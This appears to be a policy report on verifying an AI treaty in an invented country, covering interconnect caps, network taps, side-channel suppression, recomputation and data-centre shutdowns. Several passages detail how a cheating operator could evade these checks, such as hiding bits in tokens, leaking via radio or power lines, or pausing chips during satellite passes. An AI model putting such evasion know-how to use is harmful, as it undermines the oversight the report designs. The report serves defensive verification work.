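The last column assumes five minutes of computing between exchanges and no computing while the data moves. It could be wrong in either direction.

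The slowdown could be much larger. The invented country would have thousands of groups instead of 20, and averaging so many copies that have drifted apart may work badly. The calculation also covers only uploads. Covenant-72B's compression relies partly on sending only the largest changes, and different groups send changes to different weights, so the combined update that every group must download would be bigger than the one it uploads. The method may also reduce the model's quality. Covenant-72B performed roughly as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, but its developers didn't train the same model over fast links, so nobody knows how much quality was lost. A controlled comparison found no loss, but it used a 2-billion-parameter model and 16 groups.

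However, a cheater facing a cap would adjust the training method to it. With 500 steps between exchanges, as in early DiLoCo experiments, the chips would compute for 83 minutes between exchanges. They could send the previous update while computing, so a 10-megabyte cap would hardly slow them. Such long intervals may not suit large models, though. The early experiments used a model of only 150 million parameters, and Scher and Thiergart report that a 1.1-billion-parameter model did worse with 500 steps than with 125.

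Low-communication training has scaled up quickly. The largest public run in late 2024 had about 10 billion parameters, and Covenant-72B is about seven times as large. Developers have published little about such training at frontier scale. The leading companies have had no reason to develop it because they have fast networks, but an agreement would give a cheating government a strong reason to do so. A cap of 10 megabytes a second therefore looks too loose to rely on, and even a tighter one would need regular review.

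### Models too big or small for the cap

Low-communication methods usually need a full copy of the model in each group of chips. If the model is too big for that, the cheater has to split it across groups, and each group passes its intermediate results to the next. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a cap of 125 kilobytes a second would limit such a chain to about 12.5 tokens a second, compared with 2.6 million a second in Llama's training.

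Lucid Computing adds a router that sends each incoming request to a randomly chosen group, so a group cannot reliably reach the one that holds the next slice. It estimates that training a 60-trillion-parameter model, which it puts at ten times the current frontier, would cost at least 350 times as much as usual, even with its loose cap of 125 megabytes a second.

Nobody has built or attacked this design, and an AI system produced the estimates. The estimates also depend on who assigns groups to routers. If the operator could put all the groups holding the same slice behind one router, the slowdown could fall to a factor of about 25. Lucid Computing therefore wants auditors to control the assignment and reshuffle it periodically.

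The design is not meant to stop training that fits inside one group. Without any outside link, a group of 128 chips at the invented country's speed could complete 10^24 operations, the strictest of the proposed ceilings on training, in about seven and a half months. It could also fine-tune an existing model, which takes far less computing. Several groups could fine-tune a model together if they trained only a small set of extra weights. For a trillion-parameter model with a billion extra weights, a full update would be 1 gigabyte and take 100 seconds to send at 10 megabytes a second.

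Clymer also points out that developers could use isolated racks to train many small models for research and share only the results. He suggests that each rack could train a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, every few hours. That looks much too fast, because GPT-3's original training took about 3 × 10^23 operations, which would take a group of 128 chips about ten weeks. But the country would have thousands of groups running experiments at once, and the algorithms they discovered could be as valuable as a large model.

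### Inference that feeds a hidden site

In Clymer's scheme for reinforcement learning, declared chips generate the attempts and a hidden site produces the new weights, which requires little communication. Without recomputation of the declared chips' outputs, the attempts can leave the data centre looking like ordinary answers.

A rough calculation shows that no practical cap on outgoing data can prevent this. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, the 10,000 hidden chips could train on about 6.7 million tokens a second. At two bytes a token, that is 13 megabytes a second, slightly more than one group could send under a cap of 10 megabytes a second. Under a 100-kilobyte cap, about 130 groups could supply it, and the invented country would have nearly 8,000.

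Caps on incoming data help more, because the declared chips need the updated model to make new attempts. Clymer calculates that uploading a 3-gigabyte part of a model at 100 kilobytes a second would take about eight hours. Developers normally update the model every few minutes, but he thinks reinforcement learning could probably tolerate the delay. At 10 megabytes a second, the same upload would take only five minutes. Frequent memory wipes would make each upload restart.

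The hidden site could also train on answers from an approved model. Then no forbidden weights would enter the declared data centre, and every answer would pass recomputation. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that producing such synthetic data could become most of the cost of training. Caps and cable removal would do little to prevent this, and the main safeguard would still be finding the hidden site.

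### What lawful users would lose

Text services could probably continue with few changes. But Clymer's estimate of 20 kilobytes a second is an average, and busy racks need more. Lucid Computing estimates that a fully loaded 72-chip rack could take in 5 to 6 megabytes of text a second, including network overhead. Such a rack would have to slow down or compress its traffic under a cap of 1 megabyte a second, but not under a cap of 10.

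Images and video are harder to accommodate. The image traffic in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test came close to the 1-megabyte limit with no more than four old chips, so a modern rack would exceed it. Lucid Computing puts the incoming traffic of an image-heavy rack at 30 to 60 megabytes a second, which is why its cap is so high. But at 60 megabytes a second, a cheater could bring in a 27-gigabyte weight update disguised as video in under eight minutes. Scher and Thiergart suggest making most groups text-only and watching the rest more closely, or letting models receive images but reply only in text.

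Slower links would also delay moving long conversations. Operators often use the backend network to move a model's stored intermediate values between racks. These values take up about 30 kilobytes a token, so a million-token conversation needs 30 gigabytes, which would take 50 minutes to move at 10 megabytes a second. Operators would have to either keep each conversation in one place or resend its text, which is only about 4 megabytes, and have the chips process it again. Lucid Computing's random router would always require resending and reprocessing the text.

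AI agents would need some redesign under Lucid Computing's rules, because the chips could no longer search the web or run code from inside their group. A separate machine would carry out each action and send the result back as a new request. Lucid Computing considers this the most burdensome requirement for developers, but expects most services to need only modest re-engineering.

The size of the groups also limits the size of the models they can run. Llama 3.1 405B does not fit on a server with eight H100s at 16-bit precision, so older servers like these need some links between them to run it. Lucid Computing estimates that a current frontier model has about 6 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fit in a modern 72-chip rack with room to spare. A much larger model would require bigger groups, which would also make more training possible.

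### Secrets, work and reversal

Link limits reveal very little to the verifier, who needs to know how the cables run and how much data passes, but not what the data contains. The prover can therefore encrypt all of it. Traffic volumes might still show how busy a service is or suggest what kind of model it runs, but recomputation or a network tap that reads traffic would expose far more. A government might therefore accept a sealed limiter at a site where it would refuse a code auditor.

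Suppose the invented country keeps fast links within groups of 128 chips. That makes about 7,800 groups, or 390 at each site. All the figures below are illustrative.

| Work | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Removing backend cables | One per chip; two minutes each to unplug, label and seal the port | $3 million |
| Reconnecting servers within groups | The same amount of work again, reusing existing switches | $3 million |
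| Limiters | Two per group at $5,000 each | $78 million |
| Lost computing | Each group offline for one day | $48 million |
| Total | | About $130 million |

Removing the cables takes about 33,000 hours of work at $100 an hour. Ten people at each site could finish in four weeks, or eight including the reconnections. The total cost is about 0.3% of the value of the chips, below the 1% ceiling. Slower inference could cost much more, since even a 1% loss of speed would cost more than that total within a year.

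Operators could start with software caps on link speed. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that simple ones take a couple of person-weeks to build. Operators could remove the cables between chips as soon as inspectors were there to watch. Limiters that a rival government would trust are likely to take longer. Clymer thinks a year is enough, and Scher and Thiergart estimated less than two years.

The country could reconnect the cables just as easily. Scher and Thiergart see this as useful if large training runs become safe, but it also lets either side leave the agreement quickly. With 2,000 workers instead of 200, the country could plug a million cables back in within about two working days. Inspectors would see this, but their government would have little time to respond. Storing the removed cables in another country would lengthen the breakout time, because the cheater would first have to obtain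 a million replacements. An order that large would also be hard to hide.

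## Installing network taps in a hurry

The cables that remain after an interconnect limit still carry every prompt into a data centre and every answer out. A network tap copies or fingerprints this traffic. If taps cover every cable, the verifier gets a record that doesn't depend on the operator's honesty, and can later demand an explanation for any part of it. Most of the components are on sale. The hard parts are making a device that two hostile governments both trust, and making sure no data leaves by another route.

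### One request, from cable to result

Suppose a customer asks an AI service in the invented country to summarise a contract. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* traces such a request through a complete system, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes the tap itself. Together they give this sequence:

1. The request arrives encrypted. A gateway at the edge of the site decrypts it and passes it through the tap on the way to the chips. The answer leaves by the same route.
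2. The tap divides the passing data into blocks and calculates a hash of each one. A block may contain part of the contract, part of another customer's question and part of an engineer's maintenance session, because the tap does not sort them.
3. The hashes go to the verifier along a separate fibre. The prover receives an identical copy and recalculates the hashes to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
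4. The prover keeps the original data and writes a manifest, which lists the request, answer or file that each group of hashes covers.
5. Weeks or months later, the verifier happens to pick these hashes at random. The prover delivers the original data, the model and a record of the running conditions to a closed facility inside its own data centre.
6. Computers in the facility check the data against the hashes, run the model on the contract again and compare the new summary with the recorded one. They also check that the model is on the approved list.
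7. If everything matches, the facility releases only a confirmation that those hashes passed.

A check can fail for several reasons. If the prover cannot produce data that matches a hash, it has failed the check outright. If the rerun gives a different summary, the prover may have lied about the work, or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the computers in the closed facility disagree with one another, they release nothing and both sides investigate.

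### What a record of the cable adds

Sampling a self-reported log cannot reveal work that the prover left out of it. With taps on every cable, sending a secretly trained model out of the site would add about a terabyte of outgoing data to the record. The prover would have to list that data in the manifest as something else, such as answers to customers, and recomputing a small random sample would show that no approved model produces those answers.

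Taps record what crosses a cable, not what the chips compute. A secretly trained model could stay on the site's disks until its government left the agreement, then be used immediately. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* therefore aims to stop the results of hidden work from leaving the site, not to prevent the work itself. It leaves incoming data unrestricted because customers can write anything in a prompt, including disguised instructions. The verifier would need memory wipes or more taps inside the site to catch a model that never leaves.

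*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* is sceptical that current prototypes for verifying inference would work, mainly because reinforcement learning needs so little communication. Taps partly address this objection, because the prover may have to explain even small transfers that a bandwidth limit would allow without explanation. Taps would still not stop a hidden site from training on genuine answers from an approved model.

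### At the edge or between racks

Taps are cheapest where the cables leave the building. Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates the traffic there from the Chinese developer DeepSeek's published speeds. A unit of 256 chips produces about 385,000 tokens a second. Chat services often send each token separately, with labels that bring it to about 250 bytes, so the unit sends out 96 megabytes, or 0.77 gigabits, a second. One of the invented country's sites would send about 150 gigabits a second, which two fast commercial links could carry.

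Other traffic at the edge could be much larger, so Cankaya allows for a hundred times as much. Even then, a site with 200,000 chips would need only about 300 transceivers, which convert between light and electrical signals, and 150 field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. Together these would cost $885,000, just under 0.01% of the cost of the site. For the invented country, 0.01% is $4 million, and scaling the parts list by the number of chips gives $4.4 million. Neither figure includes installation, guards or inspectors.

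The prover also has to store the traffic. At full load, the country's chips would send out about 32 petabytes a day. Nearly all of that is the same few labels repeated, so ordinary compression would shrink it greatly.

A second set of taps could cover the storage network, which connects the chips to disks. These taps would record when a cluster loads a model, reads training data or saves a checkpoint (a copy of a partly trained model). They would keep only hashes, because copies of all the data would need at least as much disk space as the site already has. Storage traffic comes in bursts, and Cankaya estimates that links average only about 6% of their capacity. Several units could therefore share one set of processors, as long as the operator doesn't run every link at full speed at once.

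The links between racks are much harder to tap. Those connecting one 256-chip unit to the rest of the cluster can carry 205 terabits a second, about 270,000 times as much as the answers leaving the site. Cankaya proposes attaching a splitter to every fibre and using an optical switch to select one fibre at a time at random, so that a single FPGA could process about 0.01% of the traffic.

Sampling 0.01% of the traffic is enough to catch ordinary training. At the rates in Meta's Llama 3.1 run, 256 chips would send about 1.6 terabytes of gradients every six seconds, and the sample would contain 160 megabytes of them. The verifier could ask which declared job produced those gradients, then recompute part of the job to check that they match. If a country has already removed its backend network, the verifier would have no backend links to tap.

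| Place | What crosses | Traffic per 256 chips | Parts for the invented country | When Cankaya expects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the site | Prompts, answers, maintenance sessions | 0.8 gigabits/s of answers | About $4 million (0.01%) | First |
| Storage network | Models, training data, checkpoints | About 1.5 terabits/s on average | $120–200 million (0.3–0.5%) | Within months if urgent, or a year |
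| Between racks | Gradients and other intermediate values | Up to 205 terabits/s | $80–600 million (0.2–1.5%) | Over several years, or faster if urgent |

Optical switches are one of the main bottlenecks. The hypothetical country would need about 3,900, nearly 40% of the roughly 10,000 made worldwide in 2023. Suitable transceivers are also in short supply. Splitters are cheap, but each one diverts 5–10% of the light, and many short links have little light to spare. Cankaya concludes from Meta's data on its data centres that diverting 10% would noticeably increase the number of failed links.

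Much of the traffic inside a modern rack travels over copper, which a splitter cannot tap. The verifier would need new electronics from the companies that make the switches or signal boosters, and Cankaya expects that preparing to manufacture them would take at least a year. Taps on the outer links will miss more traffic as racks get larger. One of Google's clusters can connect more than 9,000 chips without using those links, so a frontier training run could finish there without any of its data crossing a tap. Cankaya also expects that a planned 576-chip Nvidia rack could train a model at today's frontier by itself. That forecast assumes much faster chips than the invented country's, 576 of which would take almost 14 years to complete 10^26 operations.

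### One device for two rivals

Both sides need to trust a tap. Otherwise, the prover will fear that it leaks secrets, or the verifier will fear that it skips some of the traffic. A chip that both sides trust would solve this, but nobody knows how to make a complex one. Arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both parties to a nuclear treaty would accept. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A manufacturer can sabotage a chip just by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, and the change is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

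*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* avoids the need for a shared chip by using optical splitters. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together, so that light entering one leaves through both. It has no electronics, and inspectors from each country can examine it under a microscope.

The verifier supplies the chip that calculates the hashes. A splitter on the chip's output sends the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives. The prover has the original traffic, so it can recalculate every hash and would notice a single extra byte.

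The chip could still signal secretly by slightly varying the timing or brightness of its light. To prevent this, a device supplied by the prover reads the hashes and resends them as fresh light at fixed times. That device could alter the hashes, so another splitter sends a copy of the device's output back to the verifier's chip for comparison. Each side can therefore check the other's equipment but not interfere with it.

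The prover might also hide messages in packet headers, the addressing labels that networks attach to data. Some header fields must be unpredictable, because an attacker who can guess them may be able to hijack the connection. The tap overwrites these fields with random numbers that neither side controls. Each side commits to a binary number and then reveals it, and the tap writes a 1 wherever the two numbers' digits differ and a 0 wherever they match. For example, 0110 and 1010 give 1100. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

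Hashes can leak information too, because a verifier that suspects a particular short message could calculate its hash and look for it in the record. Each hashed block therefore has to combine enough data to make guessing its contents infeasible. A tap that receives and resends customers' traffic could also alter it, so the prover needs splitters before and after the tap to compare the two streams.

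A network tap also has to be very reliable. If a tap with no backup failed at the edge of a 50,000-chip site, the site would lose $100,000 worth of chip time an hour.

### Who runs the recomputing server

If the verifier trusts the server that reruns the work, it can find out exactly which program ran. It can examine the code and compare the weights with the approved list. But the prover then has to load its weights, code and customers' prompts onto equipment that a rival controls. Isolation can slow any leak, but this protects large secrets much better than small ones. A one-terabyte model contains 8 × 10^12 bits, so at 1 kilobit a second it would take

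8 × 10^12 ÷ 1,000 = 8 × 10^9 seconds, or about 250 years,

to leave the facility.

| Secret | Size | Time to leak at 1 kilobit a second |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 250 years |
| A customer's long prompt | 4,000 characters | 32 seconds |
| A one-page description of a training method | 3,000 characters | 24 seconds |
| One important setting for a training run | 4 bytes | 0.03 seconds |

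Even the weights could leak in much less than 250 years. In 2026, Brown and colleagues compressed weights 16-fold with little loss of ability, and that much compression would cut the time to about 16 years. If each of the invented country's 20 sites had a leaking server, and each server sent a different part of the compressed model, the whole model could get out in less than ten months.

If only the prover trusts the server, the prover keeps its secrets. The verifier gets hashes of the server's inputs and outputs and compares them with the hashes from the taps. A match confirms that some program turns the recorded input into the recorded output. It does not show that the program is inference, because anyone with the right data can also repeat a training step.

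*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a way to rule out large-scale training without examining the program. A workload is compartmentalised if it divides into separate jobs that each stay below fixed limits on input, output and computation. Every job must start from the same weights and code, which the prover commits to in advance. Inference works this way because each answer needs only the model and a prompt.

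Training does not fit, because every step depends on the one before. A cheater could present each step as a separate job, but the input would have to include the whole training state, which for a very large model is millions of times the size of a million-token prompt. The cheater could instead start each job from the original weights and repeat all the earlier steps. By the end of a trillion-token run, that job would need about a million times as much input and computing as the million-token prompt.

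The proposal covers only frontier training. Fine-tuning that adjusts a few hundred thousand extra weights might need less than 2 megabytes of saved state, so it could fit within limits that allow long prompts. The verifier also needs to know that the hashes of the server's inputs and outputs are correct, which again raises the problem of building a device that both sides trust.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* recommends, as a compromise, putting at least three small clusters in the closed facility. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts a third. All the clusters receive the same data, and no result leaves until they agree. Each party can use fast commercial chips for the heavy computation without trusting them. A small, simple computer gives those chips the input but not the prover's claimed answer, so a rigged chip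 cannot just repeat it.

A cluster could still leak one bit by deliberately giving a wrong result and blocking the release. One such fault a day would leak 365 bits a year, or about 46 characters. The two governments would need to agree on how many faults to tolerate before investigating.

The working draft suggests that a facility could be as small as three racks. With 72 chips per rack, 20 facilities would contain 4,320 chips worth about $170 million. Recomputing 0.01% of the country's work would keep only about 100 of those chips busy. Fewer, shared facilities would cost less, but the prover would have to move secret data between sites.

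RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) supports the idea that closed facilities are practical. It recommends purpose-built data centres with strict internal partitions and one-way data links, and finds that operators could build them now with proven technology. But those data centres would protect models from foreign attackers, while a treaty facility would also have to guard against its owner and contain equipment that the foreign government trusts.

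### Signals that bypass the taps

Tapping every cable achieves little if data can leave by another route. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys the other routes. Ordinary memory chips emit radio waves, which researchers have used to send 300,000 bits a second at very close range and 100,000 through a 15-centimetre concrete wall. A hidden modem could send several million bits a second along a power cable. Ultrasound travels well through metal and cooling water, and one team used it to send 17 million bits a second through six centimetres of steel.

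Physics limits the speed of all these channels. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the maximum rate as

*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*),

where *C* is the number of bits a second, *B* is the width of the frequency band and *S*/*N* is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. To hold a band one gigahertz wide to 1 kilobit a second, the verifier has to keep the hidden signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise.

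Metal enclosures and filters on the power cables weaken the signal, and jammers add noise. The verifier generates the jamming noise, so it can subtract that noise from its sensor readings and listen for anything else. A cheater cannot subtract the noise because it does not know the pattern. Gaps between racks block sound traveling through solids, and letting the cooling water fall through air inside a tank interrupts sound traveling through the pipes.

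MIRI estimates that the parts cost $35,000 to $150,000 for every eight racks, or 0.1–0.5% of the racks' cost. For the invented country, the total would be about $40–200 million, at least ten times the price of the edge taps that the parts protect. Guards and inspections would cost extra, and taking apart ten racks to look for hidden transmitters could destroy equipment worth tens of millions of dollars.

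These estimates come from three weeks of research, and potential members of an agreement would probably want to build a prototype and attack it first. If rushed, MIRI would start with radio emissions and power cables, because a cheater can exploit both without installing hidden hardware. Power filters could take time to obtain because suppliers mostly make them by hand to order.

Data can also leave inside permitted traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that if recomputation tolerates small mismatches, a cheater can hide about 0.1 bits in each token. A busy 50,000-chip site producing 2,000 tokens a second per chip could then leak 10 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in about nine days. The exact recomputation that Cankaya demonstrated would prevent most of this leakage.

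A cheater could still leak data, though much more slowly, by cutting off answers at chosen points and blaming faulty hardware. This might carry about 1 kilobit a day out of a 200,000-chip site. That is too little to move a model, but it could be enough to report the result of a secret experiment. One bit can show whether a new training method worked, and a hidden site could then use the method.

### What prototypes have shown

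Stock exchanges already use taps to catch traders who try to hide what they did. The German exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices in Frankfurt to capture and timestamp traffic. Commercial taps can handle 400 gigabits a second, and a German company makes an FPGA-based network card approved for secret NATO information. But the people relying on this equipment also choose or approve it, and none of it has to satisfy two governments that each suspect the other of building it to deceive them.

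Researchers at Rice University reprogrammed a commercial switch to remove hidden messages from packet headers at 100 gigabits a second. The design relies on one party being trustworthy. In June 2026, the splitter-based design for two rivals was still only a Python simulation. It processed 39 megabits a second, about 2,500 times too slow for a single 100-gigabit link. Its designers expect that a small team of engineers could build a physical version in a few months. A demonstration would need only one AI server, the tap and a server to check the results.

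Amodo Design is testing whether splitters work on the fastest links. No independent team has yet attacked a complete system.

Nobody outside the operators knows exactly what crosses the edge of a large AI data centre. Cankaya's cost estimate depends on total traffic being no more than a hundred times the volume of the answers. Some of that traffic may be hard to reproduce. Temperature readings and precise timestamps cannot be recalculated, so the agreement would have to limit how many of them leave the site. The same file can also produce different packets each time it is sent, because the operating system divides it up differently. Custom networking software has solved this in tests on several machines, but operators would have to install it throughout their sites.

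### What haste would cost

A reasonable guess is that edge taps at all 20 sites would take 9 to 18 months. That allows a few months to build the first devices, several more for hostile testing, and the rest for manufacturing and installation. A government could save time by skipping the testing, but it would have to find the faults while the agreement was in force.

Supply chains would be harder to protect in a rush. Someone could add hidden circuits at the factory or swap devices on the way to the site. Buying components from several independent suppliers makes it harder to sabotage all of them, but takes longer. The two sides can watch each shipment together and send randomly chosen devices to a laboratory, where inspectors take them apart. Replacing the dismantled devices requires spares, which may be scarce in the first months.

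Incomplete cable maps may be the most serious weakness, because random sampling does little to fix them. Sampling is better suited to finding a secret training run's false records, which number in the thousands, whereas a cheater may need only one untapped cable. If inspectors trace 300 of a site's 50,000 cables at random, they have a 0.6% chance of finding the untapped one. They have to account for every cable that leaves the monitored area, including those for maintenance and building controls. Data-centre networks have no standard layout, and some use the same switches for storage and customer traffic, so drawing an accurate map could take longer than installing the taps.

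New equipment would also produce false alarms. Suppose the verifier recomputes 300 records a day and 1% fail to match because of software faults. It would see about 90 mismatches a month, give or take about nine by chance. A cheater that falsified one record in a thousand, equivalent to using 1,000 chips, would add about nine more, which the verifier could easily attribute to chance. If testing beforehand reduced the fault rate to 0.01%, the verifier would expect about one mismatch a month, and ten would be hard to explain without cheating.

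The verifier then has to work out what caused a mismatch. It could first repeat the calculation on different machines to rule out a fault in the recomputing server. If the mismatch remains, the prover could reveal more about the running conditions and share the original server's records from just before and after the calculation. Faults from a damaged chip should cluster on one machine, which inspectors could remove for testing. A cheater could imitate this pattern by running secret work on a few machines and calling them defective, but it would lose any machines the inspectors removed.

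*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* does not specify what a full investigation would involve, but cites the mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. Some cases may never be clear. For example, if the prover says that a failed disk destroyed the data behind a hash, the verifier cannot prove otherwise. The agreement could require the prover to keep two copies on separate disks, and treat the loss of both as a violation. The two governments would have to settle such rules before switching on the taps, because after the first mismatch each would know which rule helped its own case.

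## Switching the chips off

Cutting power to a data centre leaves much less to dispute than checking a tap's records, where a mismatch can take months to explain. A chip without power can't train or run models, so the verifier doesn't have to read code, recompute answers or trust a device that the prover built. The prover doesn't have to reveal weights, prompts or training methods. But everyone who was using the chips loses access to them.

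David (in Somerville), in the post *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (1 December 2026), argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Inspectors and satellites would confirm the shutdown, and the sites could restart later, once verification tools were ready. David does not claim to be an expert, but the conclusion follows fairly directly from how unfinished the tools are. However, a country could remove the cables between racks within weeks and might then reopen some text services.

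An emergency could have the same result. Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, which assessed catastrophic AI risks for the US government, predicted in a conversation with Shapira that a deadly AI disaster would bring the two presidents into direct talks (*"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*). He added that the technology to confirm a Chinese halt with confidence does not exist today. Leaders who wanted a deal within days would have few alternatives to a shutdown.

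A shutdown stops lawful inference as well as forbidden training because nobody can reliably tell them apart. Nuclear negotiators had a similar problem, but they narrowed their ban to what they could check. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the difference between the US and Soviet positions on a full nuclear test ban came down to how many on-site inspections to allow each year. The two sides never agreed on a number, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, which were hard to detect.

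A full shutdown has the advantage of stopping inference as well as training. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that if dangerous models already exist, governments would need to control inference, and measures aimed at training would matter less. A shutdown also stops declared chips from producing training data for a hidden site, which link limits and recomputation can't fully prevent, though the hidden site itself would keep running.

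### Four ways to stop

| Type | What stops | How the verifier confirms it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | All 20 sites | Meters, sealed breakers, guards, satellites | Very high cost |
| Partial | Chosen sites | The same at dark sites; closer monitoring at the others | The running sites could train |
| Rotating | Each site in turn | New seals and meter checks at every change | Training can resume after each stop |
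| Removal of parts | All sites, with key parts stored elsewhere | A count of the parts and a guard on the store | Spares and slow reopening |

A partial shutdown leaves less to monitor. If the invented country keeps a fifth of its declared chips running, the verifier has to watch four sites closely instead of 20. Taps between the racks would need about 780 optical switches instead of 3,900, which would be much easier to get quickly. The monitoring still has to be good, because the remaining 200,000 chips could complete 10^26 operations in about two weeks.

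The two governments could choose which chips to switch off based on what the chips are used for. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) give the example of a company that uses 66% of its computing for research into new capabilities. Under their proposal, that share would fall to 20%, and 51% would go to serving customers. Switching off the research chips would spare most users. But Dean and Larsen would rely on companies to report how they use their chips, and they think the error could still be about 6% under strong pressure to cheat. In the invented country, a 6% error is 60,000 chips, six times the hidden stock. Cutting the power to the research chips would avoid relying on those reports, provided the remaining chips could not take over the research.

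Rotating shutdowns are a weak way to ban training. A partly trained model stays on disk, so switching a site off only pauses the run. If each site runs for four weeks and then shuts down for one, it could complete almost 5 × 10^25 operations between shutdowns.

Switching the chips off is more useful as a way to install other equipment. Inspectors could close four sites at a time, spend four weeks removing cables and fitting taps, and finish all 20 sites in 20 weeks. That would cost about $1.3 billion in lost chip time, compared with $6.7 billion for closing every site for the full 20 weeks.

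Removing parts, such as power supplies, is meant to slow a restart. An eight-chip server typically has six power supplies, so the invented country has about 750,000. If reinstalling them took ten minutes per server, 2,000 workers could finish in less than a day, so the power supplies, like removed cables, would have to be stored abroad. A government could also stockpile spares, since power supplies are fairly ordinary products. The circuit boards that hold the AI chips would be much harder to replace, but their owners would fear not getting them back.

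### Confirming that a site is dark

At roughly 1 kilowatt a chip, a busy site in the invented country draws about 50 megawatts. With its chips switched off, the site needs power only for lights, cameras and keeping pipes from freezing, perhaps 0.2 megawatts. A meter on the incoming line would show the difference immediately, and restarting even a tenth of the chips would raise the reading about 26-fold.

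A site could still secretly run about 200 chips on the 0.2 megawatts. Those chips would take about 145 days to complete 10^24 operations, the ceiling in MIRI's draft. If all 20 sites cheated and combined their work, their 4,000 chips could do it in about a week. Inspectors should therefore also open and seal the breaker that feeds each rack. At ten minutes a rack, ten people could seal the breakers for a site's roughly 1,560 racks in four working days.

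Backup generators also need to be limited, because a site with two days of diesel could complete about 3.5 × 10^24 operations without drawing power from the grid. The noise and exhaust would alert guards, but draining most of the fuel is simpler than relying on guards to notice.

Satellites are more useful for checking a shutdown than for finding hidden sites, because the verifier already knows which building to watch and can compare it with earlier pictures. Once the chips are off, the cooling fans should stop and the warm exhaust should disappear. However, a picture shows only one moment, and governments can predict when many satellites will pass. A cheater could pause its chips for 20 minutes around each of ten daily passes and lose only 14% of its computing time. Satellites could help check a shutdown in its first weeks, before inspectors arrive, but the verifier shouldn't rely on them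 for long.

With live meters and cameras, a restart would trigger an alarm within seconds or minutes. An alarm would also go off if the prover cut the connection. Guards without meters might take minutes or hours to notice a restart, depending on how often they walked through the halls. Detection by satellite alone could take days, especially under cloud.

Partial shutdowns need finer measurements because some chips are allowed to stay on. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clipped a coil around a power cable and recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by an AI chip while it was idle, training or running inference. He trained a classifier on only the two permitted states, idle and inference, to flag anything that looked different, so it needed no examples of cheating. The classifier caught all 188 attempts to hide training by alternating it with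 inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If that rate held for each of 200,000 running chips, the verifier would get about 23,000 false alarms an hour. The more serious weakness is the initial recording. When Kimpson left the idle state out of the recording, the monitor flagged almost all idle time as a violation, which an inspector would notice. When the operator secretly trained during the recording, the monitor could fail to raise an alarm about later training. Inspectors would need independent evidence of what the chips were doing during the recording. A dark site avoids this problem because its permitted current is zero.

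### What MIRI's draft requires

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that countries register their chips first, rather than begin with a general shutdown. Its rules cover any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each country would have to find these groups, place them in declared facilities and hand over a list of their locations, types and serial numbers. Large data centres could stay where they were, under private ownership.

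The chips could then do non-AI work or run existing models under continuous on-site monitoring. Some training could continue too:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| New training below 10^22 operations | Allowed without approval |
| New training from 10^22 to 10^24 | Needs approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
| New training above 10^24 | Forbidden |
| Further training of models older than the agreement | Forbidden above 10^23 |
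| Self-driving, medical technology, safety tests and similar uses | Possible exceptions to the limits |

A clause on verification could override much of this. If the agreement's technical body judges that current methods can't provide enough assurance, the owner must power the chips off, and inspectors or other approved methods must continually confirm that they stay off. MIRI's notes say verification would probably require either continuous on-site monitoring or a shutdown until better technology is ready. MIRI estimates that retrofitting tracked chips could take one to two years. How many of the invented country's chips would be switched off in the meantime therefore depends on whether the technical body considers inspectors, cameras and link limits sufficient.

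The draft also gives the United States and China a veto over the technical body's decisions. As worded, a cheating government could apparently veto a finding that would switch off its own chips. Keeping chips off by default until both governments agreed that the monitoring was good enough would fix this, because a veto would then leave the chips off.

Broken and surplus chips would count as working until inspectors had supervised their destruction, so an owner couldn't declare 10,000 chips scrapped and move them to a warehouse. New chips would go straight from monitored factories to declared sites, and any factory that the technical body couldn't monitor would have to stop making chips.

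### The cost in the invented country

| Arrangement | Idle chips | Lost rental value a day | Lost rental value a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | 1,000,000 | $48 million | $17.5 billion |
| A fifth keeps running | 800,000 | $38.4 million | $14 billion |
| Research chips off (66%) | 660,000 | $31.7 million | $11.6 billion |
| Rotation, a fifth dark at a time | 200,000 | $9.6 million | $3.5 billion |

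The cost of a full shutdown would exceed the preferred ceiling of 1% of the hardware's value after just over eight days, and the 10% ceiling after 12 weeks. Keeping a fifth of the chips running would extend those periods only to about ten days and 15 weeks.

Even the full inspection staff described earlier, at $285 million a year, would raise the annual cost of the second option only from $14 billion to about $14.3 billion. With a million chips idle, the owners would save about $1.9 million a day on electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, or 4% of the lost rent.

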